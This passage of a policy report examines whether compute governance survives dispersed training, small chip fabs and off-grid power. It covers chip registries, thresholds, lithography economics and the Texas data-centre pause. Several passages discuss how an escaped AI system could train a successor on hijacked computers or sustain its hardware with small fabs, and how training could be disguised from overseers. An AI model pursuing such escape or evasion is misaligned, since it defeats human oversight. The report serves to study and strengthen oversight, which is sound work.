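Covenant-72B shows that the technique works. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 per cent after training on nearly twice as much text, although Llama 2 did better on some other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026". The same issue says about 20 participants trained the model with eight B200 chips each, or about 160 chips in all. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

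Recruiting enough hardware therefore looks like a tighter limit than slow connections. Covenant-72B's organisers had to lengthen their training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned. Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how far recruitment could go. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, could at its peak have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to what GPT-4's training needed. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for roughly a gigawatt-scale site, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

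Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that training runs over the internet could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. The upper figure depends on somebody paying contributors as well as Bitcoin does. The cost of such a run is also unclear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds promising results for models of a few billion parameters but no clear measurements of the overall cost as models grow and machines spread out.

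These figures describe pre-training, in which a developer builds a model from scratch. The developer can then improve the model by reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the best ones. Scattered hardware suits this stage better, because most of the machines only generate attempts and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. In a run called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the trained model seemed slightly worse than the original, so the run is better evidence that scattered machines can coordinate than that they can improve a model. Still, a scattered group that started with a strong model published by someone else might be able to do more than the thousandfold gap suggests.

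### Which functions weaken

Even when each site is too small to notice, the traffic between sites could reveal a training run. Kryś and colleagues suggest that an overseer might monitor how much data sites exchange and with whom. But INTELLECT-1's participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the pattern. Open decentralised runs are easier to observe because they recruit in public, so an official can follow them or even join. An overseer could not do this if the participants were a closed group.

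An overseer's ability to stop a run depends on whether anyone coordinates it. A company that trains a model at ten sites can halt all ten when a court orders it to. If a network has no coordinator, the court has nobody to order, and the run may continue even after the network loses many members. Engineers design training systems to tolerate lost machines because chips often fail, but the same design can also keep a run going after machines are confiscated. Douillard describes deliberately disabling whole groups of chips while training continued on the others. In simulations with frequent failures, the system spent 88 per cent of its capacity on useful training, compared with 27 per cent for the conventional method.

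Present networks for training AI across many data centres still have chokepoints. The participants who trained Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator (a program that scores contributions) chose which updates counted in each round. An order to Cloudflare would probably have interrupted the run, at least until the organisers found other storage. These chokepoints are weak, because organisers can find substitutes for them and the designers of such networks want to remove them.

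Denying inputs still works because dispersed training needs as many advanced chips as training in one place, and usually more. Kryś and colleagues also point to the very fast memory in these chips, which often makes up nearly half their cost. However, Google mixed two generations of its chips in a single run without losing performance, so a developer who can't buy new chips may get more out of old ones. Chips already sold therefore matter more, and a ban on new sales would take longer to have an effect.

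Spreading training over many sites also shortens the delay of building large ones. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a developer who needs ten gigawatts and could look for two in each of five places. A developer might also avoid some construction by linking existing data centres. But the chips still have to come from the same few factories, so whoever controls those factories can still impose a delay.

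An AI system that had escaped human control might try to train a successor on computers it had taken over. The Pluralis run gives a rough idea of how many it would need. Its 330 contributors together averaged about 7.5 × 10^15 operations per second over 40 days, about 1/40,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for a frontier data centre. Matching one such data centre would take about 13 million such contributors, even if coordinating them did not slow the training. Taking over a few large data centres would be much more useful to the system, but people watch those sites most closely.

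### Does dispersal defeat compute governance?

Heim and colleagues base their case for compute governance partly on the claim that tens of thousands of advanced chips "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". Spreading the chips over many data centres could mainly help to hide their use, rather than their purchase. Much of the dispute is about whether controlling chip purchases is enough.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think AI training would remain largely open to oversight even if it were spread over many data centres. They told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier models, even counting all their sites together. Governments could track what those companies buy, and cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of hardware. Ownership has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers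 control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The other 29 per cent amounts to the equivalent of more than 4.6 million H100s, about fifteen times what one of the largest data centres holds. This figure is based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025. The hardware belongs to many owners, including Chinese companies that American officials can't easily monitor. A hostile group would have to assemble a large share of it without anyone noticing, which is difficult but not obviously impossible for a government.

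Heim and Pilz's argument has weakened in one respect. Transformer reported that small sites would still need huge amounts of new fibre-optic cable between them, which would be easy to spot. Google's later training run used ordinary links. If that also works for much larger models, cable construction will no longer be a useful sign of training spread over many sites.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Mueller argues that AI is simply an application of computing, so controlling it in general would mean controlling data, chips, networks and software everywhere, which is either infeasible or requires an extraordinary centralisation of power. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller recommends regulating particular applications instead.

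This argument is persuasive about computing in general, but less so about training runs above 10^26 operations, which only a few organisations can afford and which a government can regulate without regulating personal laptops. The disagreement depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. If it always takes a frontier-sized run, regulators can rely on Heim and Pilz's short list of owners. If the requirement keeps falling, the rules will have to cover more and more ordinary computing, and Mueller's objection will become stronger each year. But his alternative, regulating applications, does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone has applied it.

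Kryś and colleagues take a middle position. They expect detection and shutdown to become harder, but they also expect large companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any technique that helps their smaller rivals. Compute would then still be an advantage, and export controls on chips would still matter. This seems right if the aim is to slow a competitor. It is less reassuring if the aim is to keep every actor below a fixed level of capability, since a group several years behind the frontier will eventually reach that level.

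Rahman (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could get around thresholds based on the size of a single site. The paper recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing and thresholds that count memory as well as compute.

### Chip registries

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip, and makers and buyers would update it at every sale. It would count chips by owner, so spreading an owner's chips over a hundred buildings wouldn't change the total. If a company had bought 100,000 chips and its declared sites held only 60,000, inspectors would know to ask about the rest, even if satellite images had revealed nothing.

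Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a rough public counterpart. For the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that four or five customers provide about half its data-centre revenue, then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the buyers' reported spending. This method works best for large listed companies, which are the easiest to supervise anyway.

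An official registry would have better data but would start late, because millions of chips are already in use and their owners would have to declare them. Earlier estimates leave about a million chips untraced. Most of these probably have innocent owners, but together they amount to more than three times the hardware of the largest data centre. Smuggling would create further gaps. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls provide no way to confirm who uses a chip after it is sold, or to detect whether it has been diverted through another country. Location checks built into the chips might eventually help.

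A list of owners also doesn't show who uses the hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents, and developers rent much of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a separate database of users, launched in September 2026. Most of the graphics cards used to train Pluralis-8B were consumer models, which a registry probably wouldn't cover, but this matters little while such training runs remain tiny.

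### Revised thresholds

A threshold can apply to a site, an owner or a training run. The European Union's AI Act applies one to the run, placing extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, wherever the chips were. Splitting the work among sites doesn't change those duties, but it makes a false declaration harder to catch. Ansari notes that the European and American rules relied on developers' own figures, which no authority could independently check.

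Thresholds for hardware are easier to check because inspectors can count machines. The American order of 2023 covered only clusters with fast links, but link speed becomes less informative to overseers as training needs less communication. Adding memory to the threshold is useful because a machine has to store the model, or its share of it, along with the intermediate results of training. A group of chips with a lot of fast memory can therefore work on a large model even if its total speed looks modest. Kryś and colleagues similarly suggest that export controls could pay more attention to the memory performance of chips and to the networking equipment inside servers.

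Memory is an imperfect indicator. Some methods divide a model among many machines so each holds only a small part, which is how consumer cards could take part in the Pluralis run. Chips that only run finished models also need a lot of memory, so a memory threshold would cover many sites that do no training.

Lower thresholds also cover more innocent owners. Hyperdimensional says that most universities have at best a few hundred graphics processors, so a rule starting at about 100 H100s, like one of the proposals in the previous section, could cover many universities. The newsletter also argues that as compute gets cheaper, regulators have to raise a threshold to spare small developers, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26. But the need to find scattered sites is a reason to lower hardware thresholds. Regulators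 could use a high threshold for costly duties and a low one for simple registration, though registering thousands of small sites helps only if somebody checks the entries.

### Cloud and financial records

Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates such monitoring as possible today. Monitoring can also suggest what the chips are doing. In one set of tests, software used data on power use, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested this method on customers trying to disguise their activity, and it is less accurate when a training run uses several cloud companies.

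Each computing provider sees only its own customers. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a run spread over several providers, someone would have to combine the totals, and the providers would have to know which accounts belonged to the same customer. These measures would not cover a developer who owns the hardware.

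Financial records can cover more sites, because chips, buildings and electricity cost money wherever they are. An investigator who follows payments may find that a dozen apparently separate sites have the same parent company or lender. In the previous section's table, those sites would then count as linked rather than independent. The method works best on companies with auditors and shareholders. It is much weaker against a government that pays from a secret budget, or against a network of volunteers who each buy their own equipment, and it doesn't work on hijacked computers.

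Electricity bills are less informative for small sites. Ansari's example is BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. No published study has measured how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm.

### Whistleblowers and inspections

An employee may know that several unremarkable sites are working on the same model, which no registry can record. Distributed training helps the overseer because the engineers who coordinate the run have to know about all the sites. One of them could reveal the whole arrangement, while a guard or electrician might know about only one building. Legal protection and rewards would make such disclosures more likely in countries where employees can safely speak to a regulator. They would do little in a state that punishes leaks, or in a project that used AI systems instead of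 engineers to coordinate the run.

Inspectors who visit one site of a dispersed run may find a small cluster that appears to be doing a small training job. To learn that the job is part of a larger run, they need the coordinator's records as well as access to the site. If a single company is responsible, they can start at its offices and then check its records by visiting a random sample of sites. A decentralised network may have no office, and its participants may know nothing about one another beyond what the software shows them. Inspectors also have little time. The Pluralis run, for example, lasted 40 days.

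## Small chip factories in place of large ones

Chip registries and export controls depend on new AI chips coming from a few factories. That would change if chipmaking were spread over many small factories, though not if the chips were just spread over more data centres. Two American start-ups, Fab2 and InchFab, want to sell chip factories that take up little more than a large room. Neither has shown that it can make anything close to an AI chip. Slow machines are one reason, but there are others.

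### Why so few companies make advanced chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine known as a scanner projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or add material following that pattern. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

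The equipment is very expensive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes a site that TSMC may build in Texas. About $8.6 billion of the budget would pay for buildings and other property, and $14 billion for tools and equipment. TSMC hasn't committed itself to the project, and the site wouldn't start commercial production until 2031. Even $22.6 billion may not go far. Tom's Hardware estimates that a fab for the current "2-nanometre" generation costs between $25 billion and $35 billion if it starts 20,000 wafers a month. (These names label generations of chip technology and no longer match the size of anything on the chip.)

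Chipmaking machines are so expensive that their owners have to keep them busy. BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs* puts the price of an extreme ultraviolet scanner, which only ASML builds, at more than $150 million, and the price of the next class at about twice that. ASML advertises a little over 200 wafers an hour for its current models. At 200 wafers an hour, a $150 million scanner that ran without a break for five years would cost about $17 per wafer exposure. If it stood idle nine-tenths of the time, it would cost about $170. Only a company with a huge number of orders can keep many of these machines working, and whenever a competitor drops out, its orders go to the companies that remain.

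TSMC has more orders than it can fill. The research firm TrendForce, quoted by LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*, says that TSMC dominates 3-nanometre capacity and that technology giants are competing fiercely for it. One analyst attributed limits on Apple's iPhone supply mainly to this shortage. If Apple can't buy all the capacity it wants, a newcomer to AI can't easily do so either.

A working AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed very close to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring, and TSMC does much of this work too. Even if a small fab could make a perfect copy of Nvidia's processor, it would still depend on these companies or need small versions of their factories.

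The largest new project, SpaceX's Terafab in Texas, is the opposite of a small fab. SpaceX plans to put processors, memory and advanced packaging under one roof. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* gives the planned size as 100 million square feet, or more than nine square kilometres, and the $16.8 billion is the initial investment. Terafab could make SpaceX less dependent on other chipmakers, but an overseer could easily find it.

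### What Fab2 and InchFab have shown

Jim Keller, who has worked on chips at AMD, Apple and Tesla, founded Atomic Semi in 2022 with Sam Zeloof, who had made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager. The company renamed itself Fab2 in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, it wants to build a "fab fab", a factory that makes complete small chip factories. These would use an electron beam to draw patterns on pieces of silicon much smaller than a normal wafer.

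The company's early goals were modest. eeNews Europe's *Garage chipmaker forms startup with processor veteran* reported that it planned to supply prototypes and small batches of simple chips within hours, whereas a conventional fab can take months. Customers might accept a high proportion of faulty chips in return for speed and a low price. Atomic Semi said in a job advert that it was "already possible to build this with today's technology and a few simplifications".

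Zeloof's garage work is still the clearest public evidence of what the technology can do. He made features as small as roughly 300 nanometres, a size commercial fabs reached in the mid-1990s. Tom's Hardware gives no figure for how many wafers or chips a Fab2 fab has produced.

It is also unclear how much of Fab2's factory exists. Tom's Hardware lists a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin, a 30,000-square-foot site in nearby Lockhart for the fab fab, and the original 25,000-square-foot fab in San Francisco. The Austin American-Statesman checked the claims about the Texas sites, and the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 relayed its findings in *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026). State filings showed a much smaller warehouse conversion in Austin, costing about $3.9 million. The head of Lockhart's economic development corporation said that Fab2 had no plant there and had never contacted her office.

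One filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), records a $1.5 million renovation of 6,000 square feet of offices into research space. A second phase would add about 7,600 square feet. The filings suggest that a "fab fab" able to ship many fabs is still some way off, but they don't prove that Fab2's claims are false, because it may have other premises that needed no building work. The local official responsible for attracting industry didn't know of any fab running in Lockhart.

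InchFab is further along, but it makes different products. In a conference abstract, *How Democratizing Fab Enables Rapid Innovation*, its co-founder and chief executive, Mitchell Hsing, describes a complete production line that occupies about 100 square metres and costs $5–10 million. TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* gives $5–15 million for systems roughly the size of a shipping container. A company profile in ISIG's *Changlin Pang* gives $1–10 million, with delivery in as little as six months. All these figures come from InchFab.

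Most of InchFab's work is on MEMS, tiny devices with mechanical parts, such as pressure sensors. AI processors are conventional integrated circuits, and SEMI's *Inchfab Inc* describes a market for devices that "fall outside" that category. An early poster by Hsing and Gould, *Inchfab*, reports measurements on two-inch wafers, where etching removed about six micrometres of silicon a minute and deposited thin films varied in thickness by less than 3 per cent. The poster gives no smallest feature size, and mentions features well below a micrometre only as an eventual aim. InchFab has since moved to four-inch wafers, and Hsing told reporters that lithography is still its main limitation.

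Other companies sell similar systems. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* advertises a Japanese system called Minimal Fab, which needs no clean room and starts at a few hundred million yen (a few million dollars). It too is for customers who want many kinds of chip in small numbers.

Critics say that small wafers can't compete on cost, but Hsing replies that how fully the equipment is used matters more, and that InchFab can often match the prices of fabs using eight-inch wafers. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. For $30 billion, the middle of Tom's Hardware's range for a large fab, a buyer could have 2,000 InchFab lines at $15 million each. To process the same area of silicon as the large fab, each line would have to finish about 90 four-inch wafers a month, or three a day. If each line cost $5 million, one a day would be enough. But this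 comparison counts only area, and a wafer of AI processors needs far more steps than a wafer of pressure sensors. It shows that small lines needn't be wasteful for simple products, but they can't make AI chips unless they can print the necessary features.

### How many small machines match one scanner

A scanner is fast because it projects a whole section of the pattern at once through a mask, a plate that carries the design for one layer. Masks are expensive and slow to make, but a fab can use the same set for thousands of wafers. An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly, spot by spot, without a mask. This is convenient for somebody who wants ten chips and changes the design every week, but very slow for somebody who wants a million identical chips.

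The number of direct-write machines that match one scanner is

N = W × A / r

where W is the number of wafers the scanner exposes in an hour, A is the area of a wafer (about 707 square centimetres for a 300-millimetre one) and r is the area that one direct-write machine can pattern in an hour.

One of the fastest published figures for r comes from SecureFoundry (2025), a Texas company whose machine uses 65,000 electron beams at once. Its chief executive, Lex Keen, says the machine patterned a 100-millimetre wafer in 15 minutes during testing. That wafer covers about 79 square centimetres, so r is about 314 square centimetres an hour. SecureFoundry intends the machine for the 22- to 65-nanometre generations but doesn't give the feature size used in the test. The fair comparison is with ASML's older type of scanner, which uses deep ultraviolet light and handles about 300 wafers an hour. On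 these figures, N is about 675.

Finer patterns take much longer to draw. Halving the size of the features means drawing four times as many spots in the same area. The beam also has to be weaker, because electrons repel each other and make a strong beam spread out. The University of Houston's *Electron Beam Lithography* describes a single-beam research machine that can draw features as small as 7 nanometres, with beam currents from 50 picoamps to 100 nanoamps. Its speed depends on how much charge the coating needs. If the coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, which is a fairly generous assumption, the strongest beam covers 3.6 square centimetres an hour. At one nanoamp, which is more realistic for fine features, the beam covers a hundredth of that.

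| Direct-write machine | r (cm² an hour) | Scanner it is compared with | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureFoundry, 65,000 beams | 314 | Deep ultraviolet, 300 wafers an hour | 675 |
| Single beam at 100 nanoamps | 3.6 | Extreme ultraviolet, 200 wafers an hour | 39,000 |
| Single beam at 1 nanoamp | 0.036 | Extreme ultraviolet, 200 wafers an hour | 3.9 million |

These results are rough. The value of r in the top row is a company's own claim about one test, and the other two rows would change in proportion if the coating needed more charge. All three rows assume that the machines never stop for wafer loading or repairs.

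Adding beams is the obvious way to raise r, and several companies are trying it. VentureBeat's *Multibeam launches chip industry's 1st multicolumn e-beam lithography* describes another machine of this kind, which its maker says it built for mass production. The article lists uses including prototyping, packaging and marking chips with identity codes, but not printing complete AI processors. Keen doesn't expect to replace large fabs either. He says SecureFoundry will create new customers for them, because companies will develop a chip on its machine and move to a large fab once they have enough demand.

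### What the numbers mean for AI chips

Replacing a large fab with machines like SecureFoundry's looks unworkable. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would need about 62 of them, running day and night, to draw each finely patterned layer. If there were 20 such layers, it would need more than 1,200 machines. The owner would also have to find staff, power and spare parts for them, and could not keep them inconspicuous if they all stood in one place.

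But few of the people or systems an overseer worries about need to match TSMC. Suppose somebody wants 10,000 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, enough for the 10-megawatt data centre described earlier. If each 300-millimetre wafer yields 50 working chips, they would need 200 wafers. Drawing 20 layers on each would take one SecureFoundry machine about 9,000 hours, or just over a year, provided it could draw the H100's features at the speed Keen reports. Thirty-one machines could do the same in a year for 300,000 chips, about as many as the largest data centres hold.

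The machines almost certainly couldn't draw the H100's features at that speed, because TSMC makes the H100 with a process several generations ahead of the most advanced one SecureFoundry aims at. If the finer pattern made each machine ten times slower, ten machines could still make 10,000 chips a year, and they would easily fit in one building. Slow writing keeps the machines from undercutting the present industry, but it wouldn't do much to stop a patient group that needed a few thousand chips.

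Small fabs matter less for compute governance than for the physical-barrier argument. Frontier developers want hundreds of thousands of new chips every year, which small fabs are poorly suited to supply. An escaped AI system may only need to replace its hardware as it wears out. If GPUs last five years, the lower of AI Impacts' figures, a 10,000-chip site would need 2,000 replacements a year, or about two and a half months' work for one machine at Keen's speed. If small fabs could make AI chips at all, the delay that the physical-barrier argument relies on would shrink long before TSMC lost any customers.

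The more important question is whether small fabs could make such chips at all. Lithography is only one part of the process. The layers have to line up to within a few nanometres, and etching and deposition have to be just as precise across the whole wafer, dozens of times in a row. A small error rate at each step can ruin nearly every chip. InchFab's published results cover some of these steps, but for much larger structures. A 100-millimetre wafer also has room for only a handful of chips as big as an H100. Nobody has announced a small fab for high-bandwidth memory, which these processors need to work at full speed.

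A small fab could instead make less advanced AI chips. Google's first in-house AI chip, in use from 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre process, and SecureFoundry's machine is meant for processes of that age. Such chips need more silicon and generally more electricity to do the same work. The penalty would be much greater at the 300 nanometres of Zeloof's garage chips, because features ten times as wide take up a hundred times the area. Someone who avoided the chip chokepoint this way would need a larger data centre and more electricity, both of which make a site easier to find.

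### New lithography machines for large fabs

Some projects might weaken ASML's hold on the industry without making fabs smaller. Substrate, an American start-up, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It says this would make wafers much cheaper and let it compete with ASML and TSMC. G. Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights examined the claim in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (2025) and found it hard to believe. Substrate had raised $100 million and was valued at $1 billion, about one two-thousandth of the combined value of ASML and TSMC.

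Hutcheson is doubtful partly because printing chips with X-rays isn't new. His father was printing lines one micrometre wide with X-rays in the early 1960s, and IBM demonstrated a method very similar to Substrate's in the early 1990s. The industry chose extreme ultraviolet light instead because it solved practical problems that X-rays hadn't. That technology then took 29 years to displace the older scanners in the most advanced fabs. Hutcheson also points out that Substrate has developed only "part of a process step among thousands". Chipmakers have already settled on their next machines, and he expects the next opening for a new type in 2030. To meet that date, he says, early production machines would have had to be shipping in 2025.

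According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, Substrate intends to run its machines in its own fabs and not sell them. This weakens the timing objection, since Substrate doesn't have to fit another company's schedule. But it strengthens the objection about the other steps, because Substrate would have to get all of them working itself. SemiAnalysis reports that outside contacts consider the lithography machine genuine, and Hutcheson's contacts told him the company has something. SemiAnalysis admits that evidence is scarce, and discloses that it has worked with Substrate since 2022.

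The likely size of Substrate's plants matters to an overseer as much as whether they work. SemiAnalysis describes light sources "on the scale of entire fabs". If Substrate made both the machines and the chips, at a few sites with particle accelerators, it would be a second large producer that the US government could easily supervise. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for national security, already funds the company.

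xLight, another American start-up, is also working on a particle accelerator, in this case a free-electron laser that would supply extreme ultraviolet light to scanners of the kind ASML makes. If it succeeds, each scanner may become more productive, but chipmakers will still need the scanner. One laser could feed several scanners at once, which gives a chipmaker another reason to keep them together.

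China's state programme is the most serious challenge to ASML's position. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light. The machine hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, so it doesn't make small fabs possible.

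If the Chinese machine works, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to deny advanced chips to Chinese developers by withholding ASML's scanners. The Chinese government will gain the same kind of control over its own chipmakers that Western governments have over theirs. Any limit on AI that relied on the supply of new chips would then need both sides to cooperate. An escaped AI system would be hardly better off, though, because the factories on both sides would be enormous and closely watched by governments that had spent heavily on them.

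### The factory that makes the small fabs

If Fab2 succeeded and thousands of companies owned small fabs, an overseer could no longer learn who was making chips by asking TSMC. But all the machines would come from the fab fab, at least at first, so the overseer could ask Fab2 for a list of its customers, restrict its sales or require it to refuse certain buyers.

Fab2 would be a weaker chokepoint than TSMC because it would sell fabs rather than chips. If a government stopped TSMC from supplying a customer, that customer would get no more new chips from it, but if the government stopped Fab2 from selling fabs, those already sold could keep making chips for as long as their owners could maintain them and buy materials. The order would slow the growth of chipmaking capacity, but it might take years to affect the number of AI chips in use.

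The companies could keep more control if they didn't sell the machines. SecureFoundry operates its lithography system only at secure sites in the United States, so customers send it a design and receive wafers. It says this keeps it within defence and export rules. Fab2 plans to ship complete fabs, which would give it less control, but its design software runs in a web browser, so owners who relied on the software would need a continuing connection to the company.

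Fab2's suppliers would be less useful to an overseer than ASML's. Fab2 says it designs and builds all its tools, including the pumps, valves and gas lines, so there may be few specialised parts that an authority could withhold. It would still need raw materials and basic components, and small fabs would need wafers, chemicals and gases. InchFab had trouble getting wafers when it began with the one-inch size, because few companies sell them and workers had to cut them by hand from larger ones. This was one reason it eventually settled on four-inch wafers. Owners of small fabs who want to avoid depending on unusual suppliers will probably use standard materials too, which many companies sell.

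The easier a small fab is to copy, the sooner its maker would stop being a chokepoint. Nobody has yet matched ASML because its machines are extremely hard to build. According to Fab2's advert, a small fab needs only present technology and some simplifications. If that is true, competitors in other countries could build one too, and a former employee might take much of the knowledge with them, as the centrifuge engineers did. But a small fab good enough to make AI chips might be much harder to build than advertised. The company that managed it would then be a stronger chokepoint, and far fewer fabs would reach customers.

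## Electricity and minerals from many small sources

AI chips need electricity to run, no matter who made them or how few of them share a building. Most data centres buy their electricity from a grid, so the grid's operators can see how much each one uses and can cut off its supply. But many developers are now building their own power stations because a grid connection takes too long to get, and an authority that controls only the grid can't switch those sites off. A government may still be able to close the pipeline to a site that burns gas, but a site that runs on solar panels has no fuel supply to cut off.

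### What a grid lets an authority do

The owner of a large new data centre has to apply for a grid connection, and planners then study whether the grid needs new lines or transformers. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) puts the longest waits for a connection at a decade. The authority learns from the application where the site will be and how much power it will draw, often before construction starts. Once the site is running, a meter records its electricity use and the utility can disconnect it.

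The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which the governor signed in June 2025, requires electricity users of 75 megawatts or more that connect from 2026 onwards to first install equipment for shutting off their power in emergencies. Summaries of the law differ on who would operate the equipment. Bracewell (2025), a law firm, writes that ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, could cut the power directly, while Utility Dive writes that utilities would do it. During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of Texan households lost power while industrial plants nearby kept running, and the law could prevent a repeat.

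A government that wanted to stop an AI system this way would need further legal powers, though the switches would already be in place. It might also have to wait, because large data centres usually have backup generators with fuel for a day or more.

### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited the projects' power use, water use, tax breaks and ownership. He wanted regulators to refuse a connection to any project that failed the audit. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, had a queue of requests from more than 1,800 projects for a total of 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). About 90 per cent of the new requests were for data centres.

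The pause covered much less than Abbott suggested. He told ABC News that he had "pressed pause on any new data center", as Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals* reports. But ERCOT said it had authority to stop only connections of 75 megawatts or more, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026), so smaller sites were exempt, as were sites with their own power plants. By the figures used earlier, 50,000 H100 chips draw about 65 megawatts before cooling, so a very large cluster could have stayed just under the limit. Latitude Media's *The grid's woes just got bigger in Texas* warned that policymakers might think they had paused development while developers took the order as encouragement to leave the grid.

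On 21 September Abbott closed this gap by ordering the state's environmental regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), to stop issuing permits related to data centres. A gas-fired power plant needs an air permit, so the order also affected sites with no plans to connect to the grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* says that the order could also affect separate companies building power plants for data centres.

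The order was hard to enforce because some Texas permits are nearly automatic. Under one type, a builder who registers a project may start work within 45 days unless the director of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) objects. Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the moratorium. TCEQ then suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications.

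The state did get more information. As few as 28 per cent of data centres had answered an earlier compulsory survey of water use, according to the Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026). When ERCOT questioned 465 projects for its audit, with connections and permits at stake, 93 per cent replied. The two surveys covered different sites and questions, but the threat to withhold approval probably explains much of the higher response rate.

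The permit pause ended in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that TCEQ restarted reviews once ERCOT had finished collecting this information, although ERCOT did not plan to report its full findings until 10 December. Within days the state had approved about 5 gigawatts of new on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January, but says she can't stop data centres that already have permits. By January, Texas will have issued permits for at least 26 gigawatts of on-site gas.

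### Power stations built for data centres

According to Cleanview, the market research firm behind that count, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centres by October 2026, with a combined capacity of over 115 gigawatts, but only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction. Many of the rest may never be built. In June, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that there had been no noticeable building work for months at Project Matador, a huge Texas site that its developer described as under construction, because it had no tenant. Even so, the energy research firm Enverus expects about 40 per cent of new American data-centre capacity up to 2030 to use off-grid power, according to Business Report's *Grid delays push data center operators toward ‘behind-the-meter’ power*.

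An overseer can find these plants without a meter. Cleanview's satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines at two xAI sites near Memphis, and its database lists the manufacturer, model and number of generating units at each plant it tracks. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how analysts connected a planned 7.5-gigawatt plant in Texas with Amazon. They matched air permits with Amazon's construction permits and with satellite images of cleared land, then asked the company. A government can surely do the same, since a private firm did it with mostly public records. But the method works best on large plants whose owners apply for permits. xAI ran some of its turbines without permits, and the court cases over them continue.

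Many of these power stations consist of small units on a very large site. The biggest permit that Texas issued in November covers 620 gas engines with a combined 2,582 megawatts, for a campus that OpenAI will use. Each engine produces about 4.2 megawatts, enough to run roughly 3,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. An owner could put the same engines at hundreds of separate data centres, where each would be much harder to notice.

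### Gas pipelines and turbine makers

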